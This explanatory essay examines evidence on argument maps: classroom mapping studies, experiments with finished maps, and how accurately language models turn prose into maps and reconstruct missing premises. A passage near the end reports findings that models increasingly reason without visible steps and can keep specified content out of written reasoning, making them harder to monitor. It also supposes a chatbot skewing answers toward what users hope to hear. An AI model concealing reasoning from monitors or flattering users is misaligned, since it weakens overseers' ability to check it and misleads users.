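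Intensive teaching may work well even without maps. One of the six philosophy results in the table comes from a course taught by the Keller Plan, in which students work at their own pace and must master each unit before starting the next. Its 64 students gained 0.42. Álvarez Ortiz found that leaving out this course and one in logic cut the average for philosophy from 0.26 to 0.19, and concluded that the teaching method seemed to matter more than the subject.

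Abrami and colleagues found an effect size of 0.57 when discussion, realistic problems and mentoring were combined, which supports the same conclusion. The Princeton seminar had all three, since students argued in small groups about real philosophical texts with an instructor nearby. Its result is therefore better compared with 0.57 than with 0.30, and by that standard it is unremarkable, although LSAT scores may be harder to improve.

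Clearing House Unterricht's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students' argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* (2023) summarises further controlled studies, which Wecker and Fischer pooled in 2014. The 1,235 learners argued with one another on computers, using either maps or scripts that structured the discussion. Compared with control groups, their argument skills improved, with an effect size of 0.39, but their knowledge of the subject did not. The effect on argument skills is about half of what Melbourne reported, but it is an average across maps and scripts, so the contribution of the maps can't be isolated.

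Committed teachers are another possible explanation. All the mapping courses in the table were in philosophy departments, and people who had helped develop the method ran many of the early ones. At Princeton, students gave the seminar an average rating of 4.9 out of 5, and four times as many intended to major in philosophy at the end as at the start. The comparison group showed no such change. Students who enjoy a course that much may work harder on everything connected with it, including the final test.

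The maps may still have helped. A map lets an instructor see at a glance how a student has understood a passage, which could make it easier to give the feedback these courses depend on. In that case, maps and practice would have produced the gain together. Finding out how much the diagram adds would still require a comparison with a prose course that offers equally good feedback.

### Later reviews

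Hitchcock (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, compares teaching methods and ranks mapping near the top. Traditional critical-thinking courses produce small improvements, and adding computer-assisted tutoring or writing practice produces moderate ones. The largest improvements come mainly from courses that focus on mapping with software. Judging by two meta-analyses, Hitchcock adds, the best method may be a unit on critical thinking within an ordinary subject, taught by a specially trained instructor, with discussion, a problem to work on and coaching. Hitchcock doesn't mention maps as part of this method. Because the ranking compares whole courses, it is hard to separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the teaching around them, as in the Princeton study.

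Research on mapping has since spread well beyond philosophy. In *Charting the field*, Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) found 45 studies in higher education, more of which involved students of English as a foreign language than any other group. Thirty-four were quasi-experiments, which compare conditions without assigning students at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Nine measured success by the students' own maps, which could show that students had learned to draw maps but not that they reasoned any better. Of the 29 studies that trained students, 18 taught them only how to use the software.

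Chang and colleagues call for large randomised trials with standard tests. Their review surveys the research but doesn't grade the quality of each study or calculate an average effect. Its details need checking, since it gives the number of students in one Chinese study as 190 in one place and 201 in another. The published correction (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2026, in *Correction*) only rewords the first sentence of the abstract.

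In work by Dwyer and colleagues, cited in the review, students who built argument maps remembered more of a text than students who summarised it, but so did students who wrote a hierarchical outline. Writing an outline also requires deciding which points come under which, so the benefit may not depend on drawing boxes and lines. Chang and colleagues describe this as a result about recall, so it may not carry over to judging whether an argument is good.

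The newest meta-analysis, by Lin, Chang, Lin and Ryoo, appeared in *Technology, Knowledge and Learning* in May 2026 and combines 14 studies. According to an announcement from FDU (2026), where Ryoo teaches, mapping tools significantly improved critical thinking and academic writing, most of all among multilingual students and English learners. The announcement doesn't give the average effect size.

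The review of 14 studies says that students improved most when they used the tools with focused, step-by-step guidance, and less when the tools ran through an entire course. This may not contradict van Gelder's view that more mapping produces bigger gains, because a course can include mapping every week and still offer little practice or feedback, while a short unit can be intensive. Learners of English, who often use maps to plan essays, may also benefit for different reasons than philosophy students who use them to analyze a journal article. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing the hours of practice and the kind of feedback in each study.

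Newer classroom studies haven't settled the matter either. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli report that Italian undergraduates got better at understanding texts and thinking critically between the start and end of a mapping programme. They describe these results as preliminary.

It is reasonable to expect a well-taught mapping course to improve students' reasoning, probably by more than an ordinary critical-thinking course would. It is much less clear that the same teachers would have done worse without the maps, given the same hours and texts.

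### From building to reading

All these students spent weeks making maps, but someone reading an AI answer gets a finished one. That map supplies the explanation that the Princeton instructors withheld.

The tests also differ from the task of checking an AI answer. They measured how well students reasoned about new passages after a course, without the maps they had built in front of them. A person checking an AI answer has the map on the screen, may never have studied mapping, and wants to judge one argument.

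Building a map also exposes misunderstandings. If a Princeton student drew claims 1 and 2 as separate reasons, an instructor could see the mistake and correct it that week. Someone who misreads the bracket on an AI's map makes no drawing that would show anyone the mistake.

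## Experiments in which people read a finished map

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, three psychologists in Galway, Ireland, ran the experiments that most closely resemble reading an AI answer. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (2010), they gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study a set of arguments about whether computers can think, either as prose or as a finished map. The map readers remembered more afterwards but did no better on a comprehension test.

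### Ten minutes with a map

The arguments came from Horn's wall maps of the debate. Each student got a version with 30 or 50 claims, presented as text, a black-and-white map, or a map with reasons in green and objections in red. The full results are in Dwyer's doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (2011).

Students handed back the material before taking two tests. The recall test listed statements from the argument, each followed by "because" or "but" and blank lines where students wrote the reason or objection they had read. In the comprehension test, students marked whether each of 12 claims from the argument supported or opposed the idea that computers can think.

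Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, repeated the comparison with 131 students, some in a lecture hall and some alone in a booth. They then gave 286 students 15 minutes to read about a new topic, whether aggression has biological causes. A week later, 199 of those students came back and took the recall test again. The average scores were as follows, with the 2010 figures taken from the colour maps:

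| Argument | Test | Text readers | Map readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 30 claims (2010) | Recall, out of 28 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Computers, 50 claims (2010) | Recall, out of 28 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Computers, 30 claims, lecture hall (2013) | Recall, out of 28 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Computers, 30 claims, booth (2013) | Recall, out of 28 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Aggression, 30 claims (2013) | Recall, out of 24 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
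| Aggression, 50 claims (2013) | Recall, out of 24 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Aggression, 30 claims, a week later | Recall, out of 24 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Aggression, 50 claims, a week later | Recall, out of 24 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Computers, 30 claims (2010) | Comprehension, out of 12 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Computers, 50 claims (2010) | Comprehension, out of 12 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Computers, 30 claims, lecture hall (2013) | Comprehension, out of 12 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
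| Computers, 30 claims, booth (2013) | Comprehension, out of 12 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Map readers recalled more in all three experiments when tested straight after reading. Dwyer reports effect sizes of 0.34 for the colour maps and 0.28 for the black-and-white ones, although the means printed alongside suggest an effect closer to 0.5 for colour. The differences in the 2013 experiments work out at between a third and three-quarters of a standard deviation. These improvements are worthwhile, but even the best group scored less than half the available marks.

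The design of the recall test may have helped the map readers a little. The lines on their maps had labels such as "because" and "but", so the test page looked rather like a map with empty boxes. Students who had read prose had to translate what they remembered into that layout.

A week later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Dwyer and colleagues had predicted that maps would slow forgetting. The result for the 50-claim argument is shaky, however, because nearly half the students who had read that map didn't come back.

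Colour made no significant difference. The black-and-white maps still had the boxes, labels and layout, which seem to have been enough.

The benefit of having a map didn't depend reliably on the length of the argument, although Larkin and Simon's theory implies that maps should help most with long arguments, and Dwyer and colleagues expected this too. Students remembered much less of the longer arguments in either format. In the 2010 experiment, the colour map raised scores by 1.5 points on the short argument and 2.4 on the long one. With the aggression material, the map raised scores by 3.1 points on the short argument and only 1.2 on the long one. Students had the same time for both lengths, so those given 50 claims may have been rushed. Nobody in these experiments read a map of more than 50 claims, and a ten-page AI answer could easily contain more than that.

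### Why the maps didn't improve comprehension

Guessing would earn six marks out of 12 on the comprehension test, and every group averaged less than seven and a half. Many students apparently couldn't tell which side a claim was on, whatever they had read. With scores this close to chance, the test could miss a modest benefit from the maps, but the results show no sign of one. Map readers scored slightly lower in three of the four comparisons in the table.

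Dwyer and colleagues suggest that students who knew a test was coming concentrated on memorising. They also point out that the students had been reading prose all their lives but had attended only a 50-minute introductory lecture on argument maps. Many people who open a map beside a chatbot's answer will have had less preparation.

Another possible reason is that the label on a line describes a claim's relation to the next box, which may differ from its relation to the main conclusion. If someone added a rebuttal to the amnesia objection on the memory-wipe map, its label would be "but", yet it would help the conclusion because it attacks an objection to it. The reader has to follow the lines all the way up to work out whether the rebuttal supports or opposes the conclusion.

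That would be much easier with the map in view, but the students had already handed theirs back. Someone checking an AI answer can keep looking at the map, so the improvement in recall matters less to them than it would to a student before an exam, and the lack of improvement in comprehension is less discouraging than it looks. The map readers might well have done better than the other students if they had kept their maps during the same test.

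### Remembering an argument and finding its flaw

None of these experiments measured whether students could find a flaw. The researchers didn't ask them to name a missing premise, judge whether an objection succeeded or say how convincing the argument was. The material contained no planted mistakes, and Dwyer chose Horn's map partly because it was "logically sound".

A student could get full marks on tests like these without noticing the flaw in the memory-wipe argument, which is that its premises never mention harm. The recall test scores how well people reproduce what was on the page, so the student would only need to write claims 1 and 2 after "because". For the comprehension test, the student would only need to put the amnesia objection on the opposing side.

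Understanding an argument is closer to finding its flaws than remembering it is, because a reader can't tell that a reply fails to address a claim without knowing which claim it was meant to address. But understanding is still a different skill, since someone can understand how claim 2 is meant to support the conclusion and never ask whether claim 2 is true.

### Would an outline do as well?

In their last experiment, Dwyer and colleagues gave 136 students a text about the right to bear arms in the United States. Some then filled in 12 blank boxes on a 30-claim map, some filled in 12 blank lines in an indented outline, and the rest wrote a summary on a blank page. Average recall scores out of 24 were 9.4 for the map group, 7.8 for the outline group and 4.8 for the summary group. The difference between the map and outline groups wasn't statistically significant.

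The map and outline groups were also reading mostly finished material, with 18 of the 30 claims already in place. Their advantage over the summary group could have come from filling in the blanks or from studying the organised material around them. Dwyer and colleagues suspect that arranging claims in a hierarchy matters more than drawing them as a diagram. Dwyer's thesis reports a similar result from a six-week course, in which students trained with maps and those trained with outlines both did better than an untrained group on inductive reasoning.

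If they are right, an indented list of reasons might help readers of an AI answer about as much as a map would. Such a list is easy to produce, needs no special software, and is already familiar to readers. It would be a sensible comparison for any experiment on AI-drawn maps.

### Making a concept map and studying one

Researchers have studied concept maps far more than argument maps. A concept map links ideas, so it might join "AI model" to "memory" with a line labelled "loses". The two ideas and the label form a statement, but nothing on the map marks one statement as a reason for another.

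Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023) summarizes a 2018 meta-analysis by Schroeder and colleagues in *Educational Psychology Review*, which combined 142 comparisons with 11,814 learners. Students who made concept maps did better than comparison groups by 0.72 standard deviations, and students who studied existing maps did better by 0.43.

Two older meta-analyses reported somewhat different effect sizes. Nesbit and Adesope's *Learning With Concept and Knowledge Maps* pooled 67 comparisons in 2006 and found 0.82 for making maps and 0.37 for studying them. Schroeder and colleagues included those 67 in their total, so their results are not independent of Nesbit and Adesope's. A 1993 meta-analysis by Horton and colleagues found a larger effect for studying maps (0.59) than for making them (0.42), but the figure for studying maps came from only three studies.

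It is tempting to conclude that making a map is nearly twice as good as studying one. But each figure depends on what the comparison group was doing. Schroeder and colleagues note that studies of map-making most often used lectures or discussion as the comparison, while studies of map-reading mostly used text. Lectures and discussion did badly against both:

| Comparison group | Effect of making a map | Effect of studying a map |
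|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Lectures or discussion | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Writing a text | 0.48 | – |
| Reading a text | – | 0.29 |
| Outlines | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Compared with lectures or discussion, studying a map did as well as making one, though the 1.09 comes from only five comparisons. The 0.72 for studying a map instead of using an outline comes from only two. Making a map may still be better, because the student has to decide how the ideas fit together. But the difference between the overall effects, 0.72 for making a map and 0.43 for studying one, probably exaggerates the advantage.

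Studying a map instead of a text produced a gain of 0.29 across 39 comparisons, close to what Dwyer reported for recall with argument maps. This is the relevant figure for someone choosing between a map and a prose answer. University students gained about the same from studying concept maps (0.32), while younger pupils gained much more in a small number of studies. Earlier research also found larger benefits for people who knew little about the subject or had weaker verbal skills, so a newcomer to a topic might get more from a map than an expert would.

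These tests are limited in the same way as the Galway ones, because they didn't require anyone to catch a mistake in the map or the text. According to Nesbit and Adesope, the studies they pooled measured recall and the more demanding skill of transfer, which means applying what one has learned to something new.

### Maps drafted by a language model

The obvious next experiment would give some students a map drafted by a language model, ask others to build their own, and test how well both groups judge the argument. No published classroom experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this. The closest studies mostly concern mind maps or concept maps, and they compare the model's help with something else.

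In *Enhancing L2 Listening Through TED-Ed* (2026), language learners who used mind mapping with generative AI improved their listening more than learners who had captions. The captions group also reported feeling overloaded. The result favors the maps, but learners who drew their own might have improved just as much.

A trial with 108 nursing students comes closer. According to its entry in Veeva's directory of clinical trials, one group gets 15 minutes of training on ChatGPT and then uses it while making concept maps about patients recovering from heart surgery. The other group makes maps using only textbooks and lecture notes. The outcomes include a checklist for rating the maps and a test of nursing knowledge, according to Syfrah, another trial directory. The knowledge test matters more, because a chatbot could improve a student's map without the student learning anything. Both groups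 still make maps, however, so the trial can't show what happens when students receive a finished one.

*Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) followed students in classrooms as they planned essays visually, asked an AI for ideas and wrote drafts themselves. Students divided their effort among these activities in different ways, as people probably will in practice, but this makes it hard to separate the effect of the map from everything else.

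*Comparison of Manually Created and AI-Generated Mind Maps* records the opinions of 34 trainee teachers who compared the two kinds of map. One thought that students remember more when they make the map themselves. Another liked the AI's tidy, colour-coded map but found that it left things out, and would use it for inspiration but not "as a replacement". Both views are plausible, but these are impressions, and the trainees took no test of what they had learned.

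A model could also draft part of a map and leave the rest to the student, as in the Galway maps with blank boxes. It isn't clear that this would work better than a complete map. The students who filled in blanks averaged 9.4 out of 24 on recall, while those who read the complete 30-claim map about aggression averaged 10.8, in less time. The topics were different, so the scores aren't really comparable, and Dwyer and colleagues never tested the two methods on the same argument. *Effects of Different Concept Mapping Activities on Learning Performance*, a conference abstract from April 2026, describes a study that compares explaining an expert's map with filling in a partial one, among other tasks. The abstract describes the existing evidence on such activities as "limited".

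Asking students to correct a model's map might work better than either, since they would have to compare each box with the text and decide whether each line belonged. To test this, researchers would need to include a group that only reads the map, and to plant a flaw for everyone to find.

### How much of the training benefit carries over

People who only read a finished map probably get very little of the benefit of a mapping course, because ten minutes of reading gives them no practice or correction. They can expect to remember more of the argument for a short time, but the Galway experiments didn't test whether a map helps people judge an argument while they have it in front of them.

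People who have already taken such a course may be an exception. Dwyer suggests that expert map readers might understand more from a map than from prose, even though beginners don't, because they would recognise familiar structures in it. The experiments included only beginners, so this is a guess. If it is correct, an AI-drawn map could help a philosophy graduate but do little for most readers.

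## How language models turn prose into a map, and how accurately

People prepared the maps in the Galway experiments, and the students had no reason to doubt that the maps matched the arguments. Readers of an AI-generated map depend on a language model having interpreted the text correctly. Models are good at finding the main conclusion of a short argument but less good at following a long one, and they too often invent premises to make an argument work.

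### From paragraph to diagram

Researchers call this task argument mining. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests for language models, describes the usual steps: split the text into units, label each unit, find which units are related, and label each relation, for instance as support or attack. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a separate prompt for each step and also covers unstated premises and inference objections. The system would process the memory-wipe paragraph roughly as follows.

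The model first lists the claims, which is easy here because each of the paragraph's three sentences makes one claim. It can then merge claims that repeat each other or form a single chain of reasoning. Merging claims 1 and 2 into "An AI model has no future to lose because its memory is wiped" would make the map tidier, but a reader could no longer reject one claim and keep the other.

Next, the model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, it could replace "such a model" with "an AI model whose memory is wiped after each conversation" or just "an AI model". The shorter version is broader, since it also covers models that keep their memory.

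The model then picks the main conclusion, marked here by the word "So", and works downwards. It looks for claims that support or attack the conclusion, then for claims that support or attack those, and so on. It identifies claims 1 and 2 as support for C, and a further prompt has it decide whether they support C together or separately. They do so together, but the prompt in *Graphionale* would give each its own arrow, the mistake Princeton students often made.

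The model also generates unstated premises for every link. It could return "Ending a thing harms someone only if that thing has a future to lose", or the more cautious version about harm to the thing itself. It then sorts any objections into objections to claims and objections to inferences. The paragraph contains no objections, so amnesia wouldn't appear on the map. Finally, the system removes arrows that merely skip an intermediate step and draws the map.

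Two careful mappers could still produce different maps. One might put claims 1, 2 and 4 side by side under the conclusion, as in the corrected map above. The other might notice that claims 1 and 2 first lead to an unstated conclusion of their own:

```
C   Ending such a model harms no one.
    |
    |  because (4 and 5 together)
    |
    +-- 4   Ending a thing harms someone only if that thing
    |       has a future to lose.                    [added]
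    |
    +-- 5   Such a model has no future to lose.      [added]
            |
            |  because (1 and 2 together)
            |
            +-- 1   An AI model's memory is wiped after
            |       each conversation.
            |
            +-- 2   A being with no lasting memory has
                    no future to lose.
```

The map without claim 5 stays closer to the text because it adds only one box. The map with claim 5 follows the logic more closely and makes it easy for a reader to accept claim 5 but not claim 4. Neither map is a mistake, and the same model might well draw both, since Pirozelli and colleagues found that the structure varied considerably from one run to the next.

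### How often the maps are right

Pirozelli and colleagues compared their system's maps of 42 arguments with the diagrams in a textbook on argument analysis. The arguments averaged about 330 characters, a little over twice the length of the memory-wipe paragraph. The system found the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. About 80% of the claims on its maps matched the textbook's, and it found 73% of the claims the textbook marked. It got 81% of the links right, though this figure leaves out arguments where the two diagrams had fewer than two claims in common. Some mismatches were harmless, such as when the system used one box where the textbook used two.

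Results were much worse on other texts. The next table gives scores out of 100 on two standard collections, in which people had marked the claims and links. The last column gives the scores of a system that Morio and colleagues published in 2022.

| Texts | Task | New system | New system, given the correct claims | Older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | Finding claims | 59.7 | – | 70.9 |
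| Medical abstracts | Linking claims | 20.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |
| Student essays | Finding claims | 33.0 | – | 85.2 |
| Student essays | Linking claims | 0.4 | 22.9 | 55.7 |

The marking explains part of this. If the system included one word too many in a claim, the claim counted as wrong, and so did every link to it. When Pirozelli and colleagues also accepted passages that mostly overlapped, the score for finding claims in the essays rose to about 82. But the system still linked the essay claims badly when it received the correct ones to start with. The essays are much longer than the abstracts, so length is probably the problem, and a ten-page AI answer would be longer still. (The newest model in these tests was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may do better.)

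A single prompt might also work better than a series of them. In a thesis on mapping online debates, Clayton found that generating the whole graph at once beat a step-by-step pipeline.

One text can have several good maps, so agreement between human annotators roughly limits how much any of these scores can mean. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reports that annotators agreed well about which sentences in scholarly papers make claims, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less about how to divide a claim into subject, predicate and object, with scores from 0.46 to 0.65. Since people disagree this much about the parts of a single sentence, they are unlikely to agree about every line on a map.

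On simple labelling tasks, models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) compared a model with two people at sorting the parts of AI answers into argument, editorial remarks and structural material. The model agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, or more often. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a model's labels for the boxes and links of a graph matched experts' labels 95.7% of the time, while the experts matched each other 92.6% of the time. Agreement was slightly lower for links than overall.

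Deciding which side a claim is on is harder. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 correctly sorted 92% of arguments from debate websites into "for" and "against". It got only 78% right on sentences about topics such as abortion and nuclear energy, where it could also answer that a sentence contained no argument. The human labels for those sentences weren't perfectly consistent either (0.72, again corrected for chance). Models also changed their answers when the prompt changed, and had trouble with implicit criticism. For example, a model might attach the sentence "By that logic, people with amnesia have no future either" to claim 2 as support. This mistake does more damage than cutting a claim one word short, because the reader then sees an objection as a reason.

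Larger models seem to do better. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) reports that larger reasoning models given no training examples were better at labelling relations in new debates than smaller models trained for the task.

In the master's thesis *A Web Application for Generating Argument Maps for Essays Using LLMs* (University of Missouri–St. Louis), Chalmers (2025) tested the kind of map a student might use while writing. Chalmers showed a model some example essays with their maps, had it map other essays, and compared those maps qualitatively with the essays. Chalmers judged that the maps reflected the essays' content. But the model made things up when an essay deliberately contradicted itself or consisted of a single phrase, and Chalmers concluded that the tool needed more work before academic use. The failure on contradictory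 essays is worrying because a map should help expose contradictions.

Some faults, such as links that run in a circle, can be found without judgement. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted structural faults in human-made graphs and asked a model to review them. The model caught nearly all the faults, but it also flagged almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same graph. An ordinary program does the equivalent check exactly and much faster, so they recommend running that first and using models and people only for what the program can't check.

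### DeepA2 and its successors

Labelling the claims in a text doesn't show whether they form a good argument. In *DeepA2*, Betz and Richardson (2021) trained a language model to rebuild arguments in full, adding the missing premises and translating the result into formal logic so that a theorem prover could check it.

Betz and Richardson created most of the training material by generating valid arguments and turning each into a short text, leaving out premises, adding irrelevant sentences and obscuring the logic. The model learned to recover the argument from the text. Roughly 70% of its reconstructions were valid, meaning that the conclusion had to be true if the premises were. When they used 16 different sequences of steps, at least one gave a valid reconstruction for virtually every text.

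Betz and Richardson describe their model as "maximally charitable" because they trained it to rebuild any text as a valid argument, even a plainly fallacious one. This is a problem for readers looking for mistakes, because the model can repair them before the reader sees the map. Philosophers have a good reason to recommend charity when refuting an argument, since refuting a weak version leaves the stronger versions standing.

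There can also be more than one charitable way to repair an argument. One of Betz and Richardson's examples is the argument that destroying human embryos is unethical because it is wrong to kill innocent human beings. A reconstruction can add the premise that a human embryo is an innocent human being, or the premise that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing a human embryo. Either premise makes the argument valid, and Betz and Richardson consider them equally legitimate. However, the claim that critics are likely to dispute is explicit in the first premise and only implicit in the second, which is a conditional.

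*ReviewScore* (2025) automatically reconstructed the arguments in peer reviewers' comments. A model writes out the premises and conclusion, and a logic program tests whether the conclusion follows. If it does, a model judges whether the reconstruction still represents the reviewer's point. If either test fails, the model tries again, up to ten times. The finished reconstructions often contain conditional premises that make the argument valid but are trivially true.

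In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), Ryu, Chu and colleagues, including Betz, tried the same engine on arguments from other fields. It recast 80.6% of inductive arguments, which offer evidence for a conclusion without claiming to prove it, as deductive ones. By an automatic count, 44% of its reconstructions misrepresented a premise, 48% included an unnecessary one and 20% left out an essential one. Their new engine checks for fallacies before reconstructing an argument and doesn't rewrite formally fallacious arguments as valid. It also tests separately for misstated, missing and unnecessary premises.

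The new engine scored 100% for validity. GPT-5.2, working from a prompt alone at its highest effort setting, scored 80.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.8%. The engine's score overstates its advantage, because it makes non-deductive arguments valid by adding the catch-all "if all that is true" premise, which lets any argument pass the mapping teachers' tests. The engine and GPT-5.2 were about equal in accuracy to the original text, with a model judge preferring GPT-5.2's version in 48.8% of comparisons, excluding ties.

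Ryu and colleagues also found that, on average, 41% of the premises in a reconstruction were unstated in the original text. The share was slightly lower for arguments written by language models, at 38% of about nine premises. A full reconstruction of an AI-written argument might therefore contain three or four premises that the text doesn't state.

### The premise that hides the gap

Language models can write a chain of reasoning between almost any two statements. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, gave a model pairs of statements, told it whether the first supported or contradicted the second, and asked for the missing steps. One pair was "Landfills also produce a lot of odor" and "Landfills are bad for handling our trash". When asked for one step, the model wrote that odor is a negative environmental impact. When asked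 for six, it started with the claim that odor indicates poor waste decomposition, then moved on to harmful gases, air pollution and damage to human health. Each step leads smoothly to the next, but the longer chain turns a complaint about smell into a much stronger claim about health.

Adding these premises didn't make the logic reliable either. Feng and Hunter translated everything into formulas and used a program to work out whether each pair showed support, contradiction or neither. Accuracy rose from about 43% without added premises to 56% with four steps, while guessing would score 33%. Translation mistakes may account for many of the failures, so the result is weak evidence of whether the premises were plausible.

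In the memory-wipe argument, the reader is supposed to notice that nothing connects a lost future to harm. A charitable mapper will add claim 4, and if claim 4 looks like the other boxes, the reader sees an argument with no gap and may credit the author with a premise the author never considered. The mapper should add the premise but mark it as an addition. If the premise is left out, the gap appears only as a line between boxes, which many readers won't think to question.

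Pirozelli and colleagues draw added premises in grey. One of their texts argues that God must inspire beavers, because they build dams of a shape that people learned to build only through centuries of accumulated knowledge. The map adds five premises, including that God exists and can inspire animals, and that divine inspiration explains any complex animal behaviour that natural or cultural causes can't. Most of what a sceptic would dispute is in the grey boxes, so the colour shows the reader where to look. If these boxes were black, they would suggest that the author had stated the premises.

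Some grey boxes don't deserve attention because they repeat others. Two of the five beaver premises have nearly the same meaning, and another map from the same system includes one premise twice, word for word.

Colour can't help readers find a flaw that the system removes from the map. The system merges claims that paraphrase each other and doesn't allow links to form a circle. If it detects a circle while placing leftover claims, it combines the boxes involved. The resulting graph is well formed, but if an argument's premise merely restates its conclusion, the system could merge the two into one box, and the map would no longer show that the argument is circular.

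*IntelliProof* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for analysing essays that suggests premises. For a link between two claims, the tool proposes three implicit assumptions that would strengthen the support, each with an importance rating and a justification. It also compares the whole argument with a bank of patterns to spot faults such as circular reasoning and straw men. Users can override the model's judgements about how claims relate. The paper gives no accuracy figures and reports no user study, so it is unclear how good the suggestions are.

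An assumption can strengthen an argument without the argument relying on it. For example, "Nobody depends on the model" would strengthen the memory-wipe argument, but its author may never have thought about users. Suggesting such an assumption could help a student revise an essay, but someone checking an AI answer needs to know whether the answer relies on it.

More detailed labels could help with this. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, object that tools for checking AI answers against source documents usually report only whether a source supports a statement. They propose classifying how the source supports it, and their possible categories are direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on further assumptions. For example, "The cat sat on the mat" supports "An animal sat on the mat" only if we assume that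 a cat is an animal. On the memory-wipe map, claims 1 and 2 would count as quotations and claim 5 as a deduction, while the conclusion would depend on an assumption.

The taxonomy is still a proposal, and Sarkar and colleagues see a difficulty with its last category, because almost any inference can be said to need a tacit premise. If a map flags "a cat is an animal" as prominently as claim 4, readers will soon learn to ignore the flags. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a simpler measure, an argument graph that records the source of each component. Readers could then at least separate what the text states from what the mapper added, and decide which additions matter.

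A model that maps its own answer brings another risk. Suppose it wrote the memory-wipe paragraph because it confused the two senses of "memory". When it draws the map, it may well confuse them again, and claims 1 and 2 will appear to fit together. Sarkar and colleagues cite a design principle from earlier work that a language model shouldn't audit itself. A different model, given only the text, might catch the mistake, though models with similar training could share it. (The chat system of Nowak and colleagues has other models check its maps, but they haven't yet compared those verdicts with human ones.)

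Drawing several maps of the same text could help, depending on how they are used. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating a few and selecting the most coherent. This could backfire for a reader looking for mistakes, since the most coherent map may be the one that best hides a gap in the argument. Using the differences between maps seems more promising. Betz and Richardson found that when their model's independent reconstructions of a text disagreed, the original argument tended to be invalid. The signal was weak, and classifiers that used it along with other features beat chance by only about 10%. Still, a tool could show readers where the maps differ. For the memory-wipe paragraph, they would probably differ around claim 4.

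### When it matters why the model said it

A map can match an answer perfectly and still misrepresent how the model reached it. This risk is growing because models depend less on the reasoning they write down. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled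 to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models (models before the later stages of training) are better at reasoning without writing it down, so this ability will probably keep growing. A model that can reason this way may display steps it didn't need, and a mapper can draw only the steps displayed. None of this shows that models routinely conceal their reasons from users.

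This makes little difference to whether an argument is sound. As Fok and Weld's point about verifiability implies, a reader who can check the premises and the inference doesn't need to know where they came from. Text fidelity matters more than faithfulness here, because a reader who finds a fault in an inaccurate map may wrongly attribute the mapper's mistake to the answer.

How the model came to write a premise matters more when the reader can't check it. Most people would take the model's word for claim 1, which depends on how a company stores its conversations, so they should care whether the model had information about the product or wrote the sentence to fill a gap in the argument. Choosing what to include raises a similar problem. If the model guessed what the user hoped to hear, it could give three true reasons on that side and none on the other. The reader could check every box and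 line on the map, find no errors, and still come away with a one-sided view.

Faithfulness matters most to someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did, such as a developer worried that a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. Even an accurate map of one answer can't settle that. The developer could ask the model the same question twice, once as a user who hopes deletion is harmless and once as a user who hopes it is wrong. If the conclusion changes with the user's hopes, those hopes influenced the answer, even if they appear in neither map.

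Changing the argument can also help show what a conclusion rests on. If the model accepts that the amnesia objection defeats claim 2 but keeps its conclusion and switches to the point about restarting, the conclusion may not have rested on claim 2. It could also have rested on both reasons from the start, with only one mentioned, so a single switch proves little. Nowak and colleagues plan to test whether their maps are faithful by making changes and observing the effects.

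## Argument graphs with strengths that a reader can change

The maps described so far give every reason the same weight, although many disputes depend on how much each reason should count. Some systems therefore attach a number to each box and calculate a score for the conclusion. A reader who thinks the model has overrated an objection can lower the objection's number and see how the score changes.

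Most of these systems use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. It consists of claims, each with a base score from 0 to 1, joined by lines that mark support or attack (hence "bipolar"). The base score is the claim's strength before anyone considers the reasons for and against it. A fixed rule then computes a final score for each claim, starting from the bottom of the graph.

### How the scores combine

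The most common rule is DF-QuAD. *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for problems such as engineering design. Under an earlier rule, a claim with very strong attackers and no supporters could score 0, then jump to a fairly high score when someone added one very weak supporter. DF-QuAD ("DF" stands for "discontinuity-free") removes such jumps.

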